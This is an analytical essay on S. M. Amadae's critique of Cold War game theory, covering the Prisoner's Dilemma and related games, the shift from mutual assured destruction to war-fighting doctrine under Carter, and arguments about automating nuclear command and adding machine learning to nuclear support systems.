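# S. M. Amadae's critique of Cold War game theory and its application to AI in strategic decisions

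## Amadae's work and the games behind the argument

The political scientist S. M. Amadae argues that Cold War strategists and social scientists came to treat game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, as a complete account of rational choice. Amadae says this view moved US nuclear strategy from deterring a war towards preparing to fight and win one. Amadae and others have since extended the argument to artificial intelligence, covering automation in nuclear command, AI systems that advise on conflicts or simulate them, and the belief that states and companies have no choice but to race.

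The University of Cambridge's profile *Sonja Amadae* lists a tenured post at the University of Helsinki, a research affiliation with MIT and, since March 2025, the directorship of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to human survival. Amadae develops the argument in four works. The longest, the book *Prisoners of Reason* (2016; online December 2015), follows one style of reasoning from nuclear strategy into markets, government and evolutionary biology. The chapter *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan* (2018) describes how game theorists turned rationality into rule-following that a machine could carry out. In 2019 Amadae and Shahar Avin, a researcher at the Cambridge centre, wrote about machine learning and nuclear weapons for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. *The Game Theory Dilemma*, a January 2026 podcast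 interview from the Center for Humane Technology, applies the argument to AI. Where Amadae's claims in the interview go further than the written ones, the written ones deserve more weight, because people speak more loosely in interviews than they write.

### Utility, dominance and equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of players, their options, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. The payoffs are utilities, numbers that represent how much a player wants an outcome. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who set out the theory in 1944, derived these numbers from choices between gambles. In Amadae's example, a traveller chooses between a certain trip to Singapore and a lottery ticket with a 20% chance of London and an 80% chance of Cairo. If the traveller chooses consistently across all such tickets, each destination can be given a utility such that the traveller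 acts as if picking the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability.

In *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the second chapter of her book, Amadae (2015) borrows a textbook example. Someone values walking in dry weather at 10, driving in the rain at 6, driving in dry weather at 1 and walking in the rain at 0. With an even chance of rain, walking has an expected utility of 5 and driving 3.5, so the person should walk. Driving becomes the better choice once the chance of rain passes 60%. These utilities have no natural zero or unit, so adding one to all of them changes nothing, and they can't show whether one person wants something more than another does.

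Unlike rain, which does not depend on what the walker decides, another player's choice may depend on what that player expects, so game theorists need two further ideas. A dominant strategy is an option that does better than the alternatives whatever the other player does. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by switching alone. Every player may still prefer some other combination.

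### The Prisoner's Dilemma, the assurance game and Chicken

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked on US military strategy. Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners, in which the police hold two accomplices in separate cells, and each can stay silent (cooperate with the partner) or confess (defect). In the version that Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa printed in their 1957 textbook, both serve one year if both stay silent and eight years if both confess. If only one confesses, the confessor serves three months and the silent partner serves ten years.

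The argument about nuclear strategy depends on how this game differs from two closely related games. All three use the same four payoffs, but each puts them in a different order.

| What happens | Prisoner's Dilemma | Assurance game | Chicken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I defect, the other cooperates | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Both cooperate | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Both defect | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| I cooperate, the other defects | 1 | 1 | 2 |

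In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the other player cooperates, defecting brings 4 and cooperating brings 3. If the other player defects, defecting brings 2 and cooperating brings 1. Defection is therefore dominant for both players, and they end with 2 each when they could have had 3 each. If *p* is the probability that the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, and defecting is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*. Trust makes no difference, because defecting is worth exactly one point more at every value of *p*, even when the other player is certain to cooperate. If both players promised beforehand to cooperate, each would still do better by defecting.

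Swapping the 4 and the 3 makes joint cooperation each player's favorite outcome and gives the assurance game, also known as the Stag Hunt. If the other player cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and defecting is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting when *p* is at least one half. Joint cooperation and joint defection are both equilibria, and which one the players reach depends on what they believe about each other.

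The figure of one half comes from the even spacing of the payoffs. If cooperating alone is a catastrophe, with a payoff of −8 instead of 1, the player should cooperate only if the chance of the other cooperating is at least 10/11, or about 91%. Two players who both want peace can therefore arm against each other over a fairly small doubt, and from outside they look just like two players who both want to dominate. Amadae distinguishes them by asking what each would do if certain that the other would cooperate. A player in the assurance game would cooperate, while a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma would still defect. Amadae objects that the usual way of teaching the dilemma blurs this distinction, so students mistake frightened players for predatory ones.

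Chicken is the Prisoner's Dilemma with the 2 and the 1 swapped, which makes joint defection the worst result. The name comes from a dare in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. Cooperating (swerving) is worth 2 + *p* and defecting (driving on) is worth 1 + 3*p*, so a player should defect only when the other will probably swerve. If the players do not randomise, there are two stable outcomes, and in each one player drives on and the other swerves. A player therefore gains by convincing the other that they will not swerve, which is why the game suits bargaining by threat. In *Deterrence*, Amadae (2015) describes a nuclear standoff that strategists first modelled as a Prisoner's Dilemma and that became Chicken once both sides feared mutual devastation but still wanted supremacy.

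### Strategic rationality and what it leaves out

Amadae uses "strategic rationality" to mean orthodox game theory taken as a complete account of rational action, in which each actor individually maximises expected utility and only outcomes count. Amadae objects to making this model the standard of rationality, so that anyone who acts otherwise counts as irrational. In the 2018 chapter, Amadae grants that game theory can serve as a method for modelling politics and the economy, and perhaps for forecasting them. For example, an economist can use the Prisoner's Dilemma to predict overfishing without believing that a fisherman who holds back is irrational.

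Amadae also criticizes how modellers assign payoffs. A utility can in principle represent anything a person cares about, but Amadae argues that in most applied work it represents only end results that an observer can count, often a good that one person can transfer to another, with money as the default.

Amadae shows what disappears by imagining five prisoners who reason differently about the dilemma. A commando stays silent out of duty. A team member asks what the two of them should do and sees that silence is best for the pair. A "Platonic reasoner" argues that two rational people in the same position must reach the same answer, and so picks the one that is better for both. An assurance seeker would gladly stay silent but confesses for fear that the partner will confess. *Homo strategicus* confesses because confessing gives the better individual outcome whatever the partner does. Amadae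 notes that most game theorists endorse only this last reasoning.

The commando stands for commitment, which includes keeping a promise when breaking it would pay. The team member stands for solidarity, in which people look for the best joint result and each do their part. Finally, Amadae argues that game theory omits value that is not scarce. One person's hope, friendship or understanding does not leave less for others, and a payoff table in dollars or calories leaves it out.

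Amadae uses the sale of a car as an everyday example. Some theorists model it as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the buyer and the seller would each most like to end up with both the car and the money, and only the threat of a penalty makes either hand anything over. Adam Smith's traders, as Amadae reads Smith, pursued their own interest but respected each other's person, property and contracts. Each would complete the sale if they knew the other would too, which makes it an assurance game. The two models differ only in the preferences the modeller assigns to the buyer and the seller.

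### The objection that game theory is only a tool

A game theorist would object that game theory takes preferences as given, so if the commando cares about honour, the modeller should put honour in the payoffs. Ken Binmore, a game theorist whom Amadae often cites, argues much the same about concern for others, which the modeller can add to the utilities before analysing the game as usual.

The arithmetic supports Binmore. Suppose the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma are dollars and each player values a dollar for the other at 60 cents. Joint cooperation is then worth 3 + 1.8 = 4.8 to each, against 4 + 0.6 = 4.6 for defecting alone. If the other player defects, cooperating is worth 3.4 and defecting 3.2. Cooperation is therefore the dominant strategy, as it is whenever each player values the other's dollar at more than 50 cents. On this view, decent people who cooperate do not refute the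 Prisoner's Dilemma, because their concern for each other makes it a different game.

Game theorists can also explain cooperation among selfish players. Suppose the players meet repeatedly and each responds to a defection by defecting from then on. A defector gains one point now (4 instead of 3) and loses one point in every later round (2 instead of 3). If the chance of another round is always at least one half, the expected loss is at least as large as the gain, and cooperation can last.

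Amadae replies that repeated games need the same two players, the same game each time and no known end, while much of economic and political life takes place among strangers or large crowds. Amadae adds that permanent defection remains an equilibrium, and that where cooperation does emerge, fear of retaliation sustains it, so the model still cannot represent someone who keeps a promise because they made it. That last point seems right. The objection about unrealistic conditions is weaker for nuclear rivals than for car buyers, since two superpowers that watch each other's arsenals for decades come fairly close to playing a repeated game. The repeated game fits a first strike less well, because there may be no later round.

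Amadae accepts that experts know game theory can represent altruists, but objects that in practice teachers and modellers put scarce goods in the payoffs and then present the solution as what a rational person ought to do. Luce and Raiffa acknowledged this shortcut and told readers who thought it "too gross an abuse of the utility notion" to imagine players who care only about money. Amadae says later authors dropped the warning. Introducing a 1985 collection on the Prisoner's Dilemma, the philosopher Richmond Campbell imagined two prisoners who go free with $1,000 each if neither confesses. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free with $10,000 and the other dies slowly under torture. If both confess, both die quickly but painfully. Campbell concluded that, if rational, both should confess. He got a Prisoner's Dilemma by inferring the prisoners' preferences from the prizes, but many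 readers would surely rather walk out together with $1,000 each than gain another $9,000 by having someone tortured to death, and for them this is an assurance game.

As criticism of how people teach and apply the theory, this is persuasive. Amadae attributes a respectable defence of pessimistic payoffs to the game theorist Roger Myerson, who argues that assuming the worst about people makes it possible to design institutions that work even for egoists. Amadae replies that people learn the rules of conduct they are taught. In a podcast interview, Weird Economies' *The Game at War with the World*, Amadae called the teaching indoctrination and said that students, "as far as I can tell, invariably", absorb the outlook of the player in the game. That judgement comes from Amadae's own research and years of teaching. It may well be true of some students, but showing that it is true of all of them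 would take much more evidence.

Amadae's stronger claim, that utilities in game theory cannot reflect how an outcome came about, goes too far. Myerson's textbook, which Amadae quotes, defines a prize as a description of everything the decision-maker cares about in the result, so "free, after betraying my partner" and "free, with my partner" can be different prizes. Modellers seldom write payoffs this way because they want numbers they can observe, but this is again their choice and not a requirement of the theory.

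Solidarity is harder to fit into standard game theory, because a team member may want exactly what *Homo strategicus* wants and still reason differently, by asking "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?". This difference remains even when both players have the same goal. If two combinations of choices are stable, players who each reason alone must still guess which one the other expects, while team members pick the better one and act on it. Michael Bacharach, whose work Amadae cites, built a theory of such team reasoning, which Amadae describes as a minority position within game theory.

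The argument about nuclear strategy requires the criticism of practice to be true in only one historical case. Strategists must have written down the payoffs of a player who prefers dominance to peace, and then treated the game's solution as advice. The argument does not depend on the stronger claim.

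## Why Amadae says game theory favoured preparing to fight a nuclear war

American strategists long disagreed about how nuclear weapons deter an attack. Supporters of mutual assured destruction (MAD) wanted each side to keep forces, such as missiles on submarines, that could survive an attack and destroy the attacker in return. Supporters of nuclear utilization targeting selection (NUTS) thought a country should deter by being ready to fight and prevail at every level of nuclear war, from one small warhead to a full exchange. This ability, called escalation dominance, was meant to leave the opponent with nothing to gain by escalating.

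Amadae writes that most Americans believe their country relies on MAD, but that NUTS had won the policy debate by 1980 and has governed US strategy since. Amadae blames much of NUTS's victory on strategic rationality. The argument runs as follows.

1. Strategists model the nuclear standoff as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side would most like to defeat the other.
2. A rational actor does only what pays at the moment of acting, whatever it threatened or promised earlier.
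3. Once an attack has destroyed a country, retaliating brings that country no benefit. The attacker can work this out in advance, so the threat behind MAD is not credible.
4. Fighting to win could still bring a benefit after the first attack, so only a readiness to fight and prevail makes deterrence credible.
5. Strategic rationality therefore selects NUTS, even though neither superpower can achieve superiority over the other.

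Amadae calls the victory of NUTS "logically unassailable" for anyone who accepts the Prisoner's Dilemma model and believes that all reasoning is strategic. Because those assumptions lead to planning to win an unwinnable war, Amadae concludes that strategists should have rejected both the model and this view of reason.

### The credibility problem and the toxin puzzle

The third step is the credibility problem. A threat to retaliate deters an attacker only if the attacker believes it, but a country that has already been attacked would gain nothing by carrying it out. Amadae compares the threat to a promise between the two prisoners to stay silent, which each would do better to break.

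The philosopher Gregory Kavka isolated the problem in a 1983 thought experiment, the toxin puzzle. A being that can predict people's behaviour offers you a million dollars if you intend today to drink a toxin tomorrow. The toxin would make you very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You would get the money before the time came to drink, so drinking would then only make you ill. If you do only what benefits you at the moment of acting, you won't drink. You know this today, so you can't intend to drink, and you don't get the money. A deterrent threat has the same structure, because intending to retaliate helps deter an attack, but retaliating gains nothing once the attack has happened.

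Some philosophers reject the second step of the argument for this reason. David Gauthier argued in 1984 that if it is rational to form a deterrent intention, it is also rational to act on it after deterrence fails. Most people would find such retaliation hard to justify, but even theorists of rational choice disagree about whether the rationality of an act depends only on the situation at the time of acting.

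Kavka had given the problem a moral form in 1978. He imagined a country that can probably prevent a terrible attack, but only by intending to do comparable harm to innocent people if the attack comes. He argued that a rational and good leader cannot form that intention, because the leader would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry it out. The leader could instead hand the decision to a machine, corrupt their own character, or leave the threat to someone with fewer scruples. In *Government*, the introduction to the book's second part, Amadae (2015) remarks that this offered little help to President Jimmy Carter, whose devout conscience made a threat to kill millions for no purpose especially hard to believe.

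### Carter and Presidential Directive 59

Carter entered office in 1977 leaning towards minimum deterrence, the view that a small force able to survive an attack is enough. According to James Schlesinger, who served in his cabinet, Carter said that a single Poseidon submarine could destroy the Soviet Union and that "we really don't need any more". In March 1978 he postponed the neutron bomb, a warhead that kills with radiation while doing less damage to buildings, against the advice of all his national security advisers. Yet in 1980 he signed Presidential Directive 59, which directed the United States to prepare to fight a nuclear war lasting weeks or months. Amadae uses memos from Carter's presidential library to trace the change to Schlesinger and to the staff of Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser.

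Schlesinger had been an analyst at RAND before he became secretary of defense. In January 1974, while he was secretary, President Nixon signed the memorandum NSDM-242, which told planners to prepare limited nuclear strikes. The strikes were to spare some valuable targets at first, so that the United States could threaten them later in the war, and to aim at whatever the Soviet Union would need to recover. Carter wanted Schlesinger back at the Defense Department but realised that his more liberal advisers would object, so he made him secretary of energy, in charge of producing the country's nuclear warheads. In November 1978 Schlesinger got approval to make the neutron bomb's components, which by his account left the country "six hours away" from having the weapon that Carter had put off.

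Amadae shows that Brzezinski's staff drafted the directive, which historians usually credit to Harold Brown, the secretary of defense. The staff also planned how to get it past Brown, who doubted that anyone could keep a nuclear war under control. At a meeting in April 1979, Brown said that planners should concentrate on all-out war because any nuclear war would most likely be all-out. Brzezinski answered that all-out war becomes more likely if it is the only kind the country can fight. In July 1980 Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, wrote that Brzezinski had "dragged Brown along", and Brzezinski told Carter that the basic direction came from "the Schlesinger effort in 1974".

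Brian Auten explains the same change differently in his book *Carter's Conversion*. He argues that Carter's team learned from their years in office that the world worked as offensive realists describe it. Offensive realism is the theory that states can be safe only by gaining power over others, because no higher authority protects them. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 strengthened that view in Washington.

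Amadae agrees that offensive realism came to dominate Carter's White House, but says officials took it from Schlesinger's doctrine rather than the facts. In Amadae's account, offensive realism and game theory share their main assumptions. Both treat value as scarce resources that one side can take from another, and power as the ability to threaten harm. Neither sets a point at which a state has enough security and stops wanting more. Classical liberals and defensive realists think that states can distinguish self-defence from conquest, and can offer "peace for peace" as well as "war for war". On their view, two states that stop threatening each other also gain secure possession of what they have, which neither could seize. Secure possession is worth more to an owner than the goods alone, and Amadae calls the difference the "prospect dividend".

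The timing supports Amadae on one point. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan cannot have started the change, because Brzezinski's staff were already discussing crisis bargaining and how to manage a nuclear war eight months earlier. But Auten's explanation does not depend on the invasion alone, and shared assumptions do not show that officials got their realism from game theory.

The memos are also much better evidence of who wrote the directive than of why Carter accepted it. The ones Amadae quotes discuss flexibility, bargaining and targets, but never mention the Prisoner's Dilemma. Amadae thinks it unlikely that Carter knew Kavka's papers. The change may also have been smaller than the story suggests. A 1980 memorandum for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee said that MAD had "never really been in force" as a plan for using the weapons, and called the directive another step in a long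 evolution. US war plans had included most of the relevant military targets since 1962. Amadae replies that Carter's commitment to buying powerful first-strike weapons and preparing for a long nuclear war was still unprecedented.

### Did Schelling use a Prisoner's Dilemma?

Amadae (2015) writes in *Assurance* that the economist Thomas Schelling, one of the most influential nuclear strategists, used a Prisoner's Dilemma in 1960 to defend MAD. In *Deterrence*, Amadae adds that Schelling believed the standoff resembled an assurance game, then turned it into a Prisoner's Dilemma because neither side could be sure of the other, an uncertainty he "quantified as 80% risk".

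Schelling set out the model in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND paper that became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960; 1980 edition). He begins with a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. In this assurance game, both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to. In *Strategy as Intellectual History*, a review of Amadae's book, Isaac (2018) likewise presents the story as a common interest in peace that mutual fear can destroy.

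Schelling assigns peace a value of 1 for each side and a successful surprise attack only 0.5, so both sides prefer peace. He then recalculates the payoffs, assuming that each side may attack even when it has chosen not to, through irrationality, a mistake or a hidden preference for war.

| What the two sides choose | No such risk | 20% risk on each side | 80% risk on each side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
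| Neither attacks | 1 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| I attack, the other does not | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Both attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The other attacks, I do not | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.1 |

With a 20% risk on each side, the chance that peace holds is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The two cases in which only one side attacks cancel out, so choosing peace is worth 0.64. Attacking a side that has chosen peace brings 0.5 in the 80% of cases in which that side holds back, so it is worth 0.4. Both sides still do best by choosing peace, and Schelling calls risks of this size "innocuous". Once the risk on each side passes 50%, attacking is the better choice whatever the other side chooses. At 80%, for example, peace is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, which Schelling says corresponds to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

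Schelling used both games but started from the assurance game, and the 80% figure was one of several illustrations, not his estimate of the Soviet risk. His players' preferences also never change. Each player would hold back if certain that the other would too, which is Amadae's own test for telling frightened players from predatory ones.

Schelling's advice also conflicts with NUTS. He argues that a country may gain by visibly reducing its own ability to surprise the enemy, or even by paying to improve the enemy's warning system. He also did not find that rational players go to war simply because each fears that the other is afraid of it. If both know the basic risks, either those risks already justify an attack or neither side attacks. Mutual fear can still escalate when warning systems make mistakes, because a side that grows more afraid may make its system more sensitive, which causes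 more false alarms and frightens the other side in turn.

The claim about modelling is more accurate about other strategists. Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, a history of Schelling's work, says that to many defence intellectuals the Prisoner's Dilemma seemed to describe the standoff. Even the political scientist Robert Jervis, a leading defender of MAD, described Schelling's model as a single-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Readers do seem to have stopped distinguishing between the two games, as Amadae says.

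The credibility problem does not depend on which game the superpowers were playing, because retaliation after total destruction is just as pointless for a country that had wanted peace. The game does affect how much a country needs the threat to retaliate, since an opponent who prefers peace and feels safe has no reason to attack.

### Whether a small chance of retaliation is enough

Even a small chance of retaliation can be enough to deter an attacker. Suppose the attacker gains 10 if the victim does not retaliate and loses 1,000 if the victim does. If the chance of retaliation is *p*, the expected value of attacking is 10(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, or 10 − 1,010*p*. This falls below zero once *p* passes 10/1,010, or about 0.99%, so an attacker who is 99% sure that the victim will not retaliate should still hold back.

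Kavka used a version of this reply in 1980 to answer his own earlier worry. He compared disarmament, MAD and NUTS by their expected results and chose MAD. He thought disarming was too likely to lead to Soviet domination, and preparing to fight would require weapons that look like preparations for a first strike. He thought the threat of retaliation would be plausible enough as long as the Soviet Union could not be 100% certain of escaping it.

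Schelling had gone further by applying the idea to crises. The India Forum (2025) summarises his 1959 argument that when nuclear war would destroy both sides, a country cannot credibly threaten to start one, but it can credibly threaten to create a situation that might lead to one. This can work without leaders choosing destruction because, as Schelling points out, no government has a firm plan for every contingency or complete control of its own actions, so a country may enter a crisis, try its best to get out and fail.

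Amadae cites Jervis, who quotes the historian Lawrence Freedman's view that deterrence by manipulating risk "is a dead end" even if it works. In Amadae's reading, a country that prepares to accept its own destruction to keep the peace has abandoned strategic rationality. Jervis made a similar point in 1979, when he wrote that MAD would not work if people were totally rational, because anyone who expects retaliation must think the other side less than rational.

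This is a fair point about the country making the threat, but the calculation above is the attacker's. An attacker who maximises expected utility and cannot rule out a 1% chance that the victim will retaliate from anger, confusion or standing orders is following strategic rationality. Amadae's argument works only if each side is certain that the other is perfectly rational, and no government has ever been that certain about an enemy. Amadae concedes that Kavka's paper seems to defend MAD within strategic rationality, but objects that Kavka also went beyond strategic rationality by recommending that the superpowers build trust. That is true, but his case for keeping the deterrent in the meantime doesn't depend on trust.

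The reply that a small chance of retaliation can deter an attack is weaker when the attacker has more to gain. If overrunning Western Europe were worth 200 to the Soviet Union instead of 10, deterrence would require about a 17% chance of retaliation, and Soviet leaders might well doubt that an American president would risk American cities for European ones. Supporters of NUTS had good reason to worry about this, and it was why Schlesinger valued the neutron bomb.

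But the same arithmetic applies to NUTS. Suppose a limited American strike gains 10 if the war stays limited and loses 1,000 if it does not. The strike stops being worthwhile once the chance of escalation passes 0.99%, and Soviet officials often implied that any nuclear attack would bring massive retaliation. Brown thought that nobody could guarantee control over even a "tightly controlled use" of nuclear weapons. If he was right, a threat to fight a limited nuclear war is also hard to believe. Amadae reports that showing the intention to fight mattered more in this strategy than being able to win. If so, NUTS also deters by leaving the enemy unsure, and the weakness of MAD does not show that NUTS is necessary.

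Other theorists who assumed rational states reached nearly the opposite conclusion to that of NUTS. The game theorist Frank Zagare recounts in *Perfect Deterrence Theory* that one school held relations between two nuclear powers to be exceedingly stable, because the probability of war approaches zero as its costs rise. Its members saw an accident as the main danger.

### How much game theory shaped the policy

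Schelling denied that game theory had shaped nuclear strategy. In 1964 he called the idea "not a bad guess" but "a wrong one", and he said much the same forty years later. Wilson, who interviewed him before he died in 2016, argues that Schelling's central idea, that deterrence can be stable, came from the Keynesian models of the national economy he had trained on in the 1940s. Other strategists then attached the idea to basing and targeting plans they had worked out years earlier. Schelling had an interest in rejecting the charge, but game theorists with less at stake agreed with him. Martin Shubik found little evidence of game theory in *The Strategy of Conflict* when he reviewed it in 1961, and Barry O'Neill calls game theory's influence on nuclear strategy a "myth". Wilson is more cautious, noting that the 1958 paper does use a payoff table and starts from a genuine game.

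Amadae also reports that RAND's staff had grown disenchanted with game theory by the 1960s because it had not produced a science of warfare. This weakens the causal claim, since Carter signed the directive more than a decade later. Amadae replies that the Pentagon still set up an agency for war-gaming, and that one of the agency's simulations supported the case for NUTS under Carter. But a war game in which American officers plan the Soviet side's moves doesn't require a payoff table or an equilibrium, and planners could run one without accepting anything Amadae objects to in game theory.

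Amadae also exempts Schelling, Jervis and the game theorist Steven Brams, who knew the theory well and favoured restraint, though in 2015 Amadae had found it hard to tell which side Brams would take. Amadae's explanation is that nobody managed to defend restraint from within the theory, but the 1% calculation is such a defence. In the 2018 chapter, Amadae accepts that domestic politics and the weapons industry may have contributed to US reliance on nuclear weapons, but calls rational deterrence theory "at least equally complicit". The Carter memos don't support so exact a division of blame.

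Scholars in several fields reviewed *Prisoners of Reason*, including James Midgley (2016) in the *Journal of Sociology & Social Welfare* and David Levy (2019) in the *Journal of the History of Economic Thought*. Isaac reviewed it alongside Ron Robin's book on the strategists Albert and Roberta Wohlstetter and wrote that both books find central themes of postwar social and political thought in the history of strategy. Amadae's case is stronger as a history of ideas than as an explanation of one president's decision.

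The evidence better supports a more modest causal claim, that officials who already wanted flexible nuclear options could point to the credibility problem, and that supporters of MAD struggled to answer them. Brown did not need game theory to see this problem. Although he thought fighting a nuclear war made little sense, he admitted to Congress in January 1978 that the United States might conceivably not carry out its mission of assured destruction if deterrence failed.

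## From rule-following rationality to automated nuclear command

In a 2018 chapter, Amadae argues that no one who accepts strategic rationality can object to a machine making decisions about nuclear war. The argument rests on "computable rationality", Amadae's term for rational choice treated as rule-following that a machine could carry out without understanding. This argument doesn't depend on how much game theory influenced Carter.

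### Rationality without understanding

Amadae begins with *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2013), in which the historian Paul Erickson and five co-authors argue that Cold War researchers replaced reason with rationality. Reason had included exercising judgement and forming new ideas, while rationality meant calculating by rules. Researchers could therefore describe business firms, chess players, computers and nuclear superpowers all as "rational actors". Game theory suited this approach because von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted instructions for every situation a player might face.

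Drawing on the mathematicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, Amadae gives four conditions for a computable procedure. It must consist of a finite list of precise instructions, always give the same result after a finite number of steps, be something a person could carry out without a machine, and require no understanding of what the instructions mean. Amadae prefers the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that a rule does not settle how to apply it, so someone has to judge.

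The missing element, which Amadae calls intelligibility, is the decision-maker's grasp of what an action means and why it is done. In the film *Hidden Figures*, for example, a NASA mathematician works on the astronaut John Glenn's path back to Earth, and unlike the computer, she can vouch for what the figures mean.

If rationality is only rule-following, the theory doesn't distinguish a human decision-maker from a machine. Binmore wrote that it is natural to model a rational player as a "suitably programmed computing machine", and the historian of economics Philip Mirowski describes how computers encouraged people to think of the mind as a machine. Amadae concludes that, by the standards of strategic rationality, replacing a president with a program would lose nothing needed for good decisions.

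In 1983 the political scientist Daniel Deudney described a possible progression from MAD to NUTS to DEAD, or "Destructive-Entrusted Automation Devices", in which leaders would rely on automation because they would have so little time to decide. Amadae adds that a nuclear war would probably kill people in the chain of command, which gives planners another reason to rely on computers. Erickson and his co-authors think this mindless kind of rationality has receded since the Cold War, but Amadae says it has never been more entrenched.

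### Why a computable choice need not go to a machine

A machine's ability to compute a choice does not show that anyone should let it choose. For example, a program may calculate the right dose of a drug, but a hospital may still want a doctor to approve it in case the program has the wrong patient's records. This objection is about consequences, so a believer in strategic rationality can make it as easily as anyone else.

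Suppose that under human control the chance of a nuclear attack is 0.1% a year. Automatic retaliation halves it to 0.05%, but adds a 0.1% yearly chance that the machine launches by mistake. The yearly risk of war is then about 0.15%, so anyone who maximises expected utility and thinks both kinds of war equally bad should keep human control. Automation is worthwhile only if it prevents more wars than it starts, and if even a 1% chance of retaliation deters an attacker, automation has few wars left to prevent.

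False alarms are a serious problem because real attacks are so rare. Suppose an attack comes on one day in a million, and a warning system detects every attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. Only about one alarm in 100 would be real, so a machine that launched at every alarm would nearly always be wrong, even though the warning system would look excellent by ordinary standards.

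Game theory also specifies less of a machine's decision than Amadae's argument requires. Game theorists take preferences as given, so a person must still decide how bad losing a city would be. Amadae notes that game theory guarantees a single solution only in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Nuclear war is not zero-sum, since both sides can lose. In Chicken, for example, a program would find two stable outcomes and need another rule to choose between them.

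Automatic retaliation also creates a difficulty for Amadae's claim that strategic rationality selects NUTS. The credibility problem applies to machines too, since one that maximised expected utility at the moment of acting would not retaliate. Automatic retaliation is credible only if the machine follows a fixed rule without reconsidering. Strategic rationality still allows leaders to install such a machine, because doing so before any attack can deter one. Kavka ruled out hiring someone to pour the toxin down your throat because that would make his toxin puzzle easy, but nothing rules out such arrangements in nuclear strategy.

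A country that bound itself in this way could make the threat behind MAD credible even if it could not win at any level of war. Automation is therefore an alternative to NUTS as well as a possible next step after it. In 1960, Herman Kahn, the RAND strategist whom Amadae credits with the NUTS position, considered an extreme version, a "Doomsday Machine" that would destroy all human life if an enemy attacked. He thought it would deter very well, but rejected it because nobody could control it and a failure would kill too many people.

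NUTS creates some pressure to automate. If each side aims at the other's missiles and command posts, each has reason to launch before the enemy's warheads land, and a machine can do that faster than a committee. MAD requires forces that can survive an attack, which gives leaders time to wait. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes the same pressure today. A state that fears AI will help an enemy find its missiles may decide to launch on warning.

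### Perimeter and an American "Dead Hand"

The Soviet Union built a nearly automatic retaliation system called Perimeter, often known as the Dead Hand, which went into service in 1985. According to a 2009 *Wired* article by the journalist Nicholas Thompson, a senior official had to switch it on during a crisis. It then used seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it detected any and had lost contact with the General Staff, it gave launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

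Perimeter was a poor way to make a threat credible, because the Soviet leadership kept it secret and it couldn't deter an enemy that didn't know about it. Valery Yarynich, an officer who had worked on it, told Thompson that its purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. If Yarynich was right, partial automation gave leaders more time, and people in the bunker still made the final decision.

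Adam Lowther's proposal for an American equivalent is closer to what Amadae fears. In a 2019 essay for *War on the Rocks*, Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, both specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons would leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide on a response and send orders. To keep retaliation credible, they suggested an AI system that would detect an attack and direct American forces according to responses chosen in advance.

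But the problem they described has other solutions, such as the letters each British prime minister writes with instructions for submarine commanders in case an attack destroys the government. The letters provide for the loss of the leadership without automating or rushing the decision, and because nobody else knows their contents, an attacker can't count on escaping retaliation. A strategist could prefer them to Lowther's system on grounds of expected utility alone.

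### Machine learning at the edges of nuclear command

In their chapter *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, Avin and Amadae (2019) look beyond launch systems to the satellites, planning simulators and news networks that inform decisions. Militaries guard their core nuclear systems closely and hesitate to add machine learning to them. They are more likely to add it to these supporting systems, which get less scrutiny.

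Nuclear deterrence requires weapons that are always ready for a legitimate order and that no unauthorized person can use. Machine learning threatens both conditions. Engineers can inspect the rules in ordinary software, but a system that has learned from data may behave in ways they can't check as thoroughly. An adversary can also design inputs that make it give wrong answers. Many military systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so an attacker might interfere with one of these systems thinking it is conventional, while the victim sees an attack on its nuclear deterrent.

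Avin and Amadae argue that threatening retaliation is a poor answer to such interference, because deterrence requires showing an enemy what you can do and cyber operations depend on secrecy. A state may not know that someone has tampered with its systems, or who did it. It may then make reckless threats with weapons that no longer work, or strike early because it wrongly thinks they are about to fail. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review suggested deterring cyberattacks with the threat of nuclear retaliation. Avin and Amadae say this would create another way for a false alarm to start a war.

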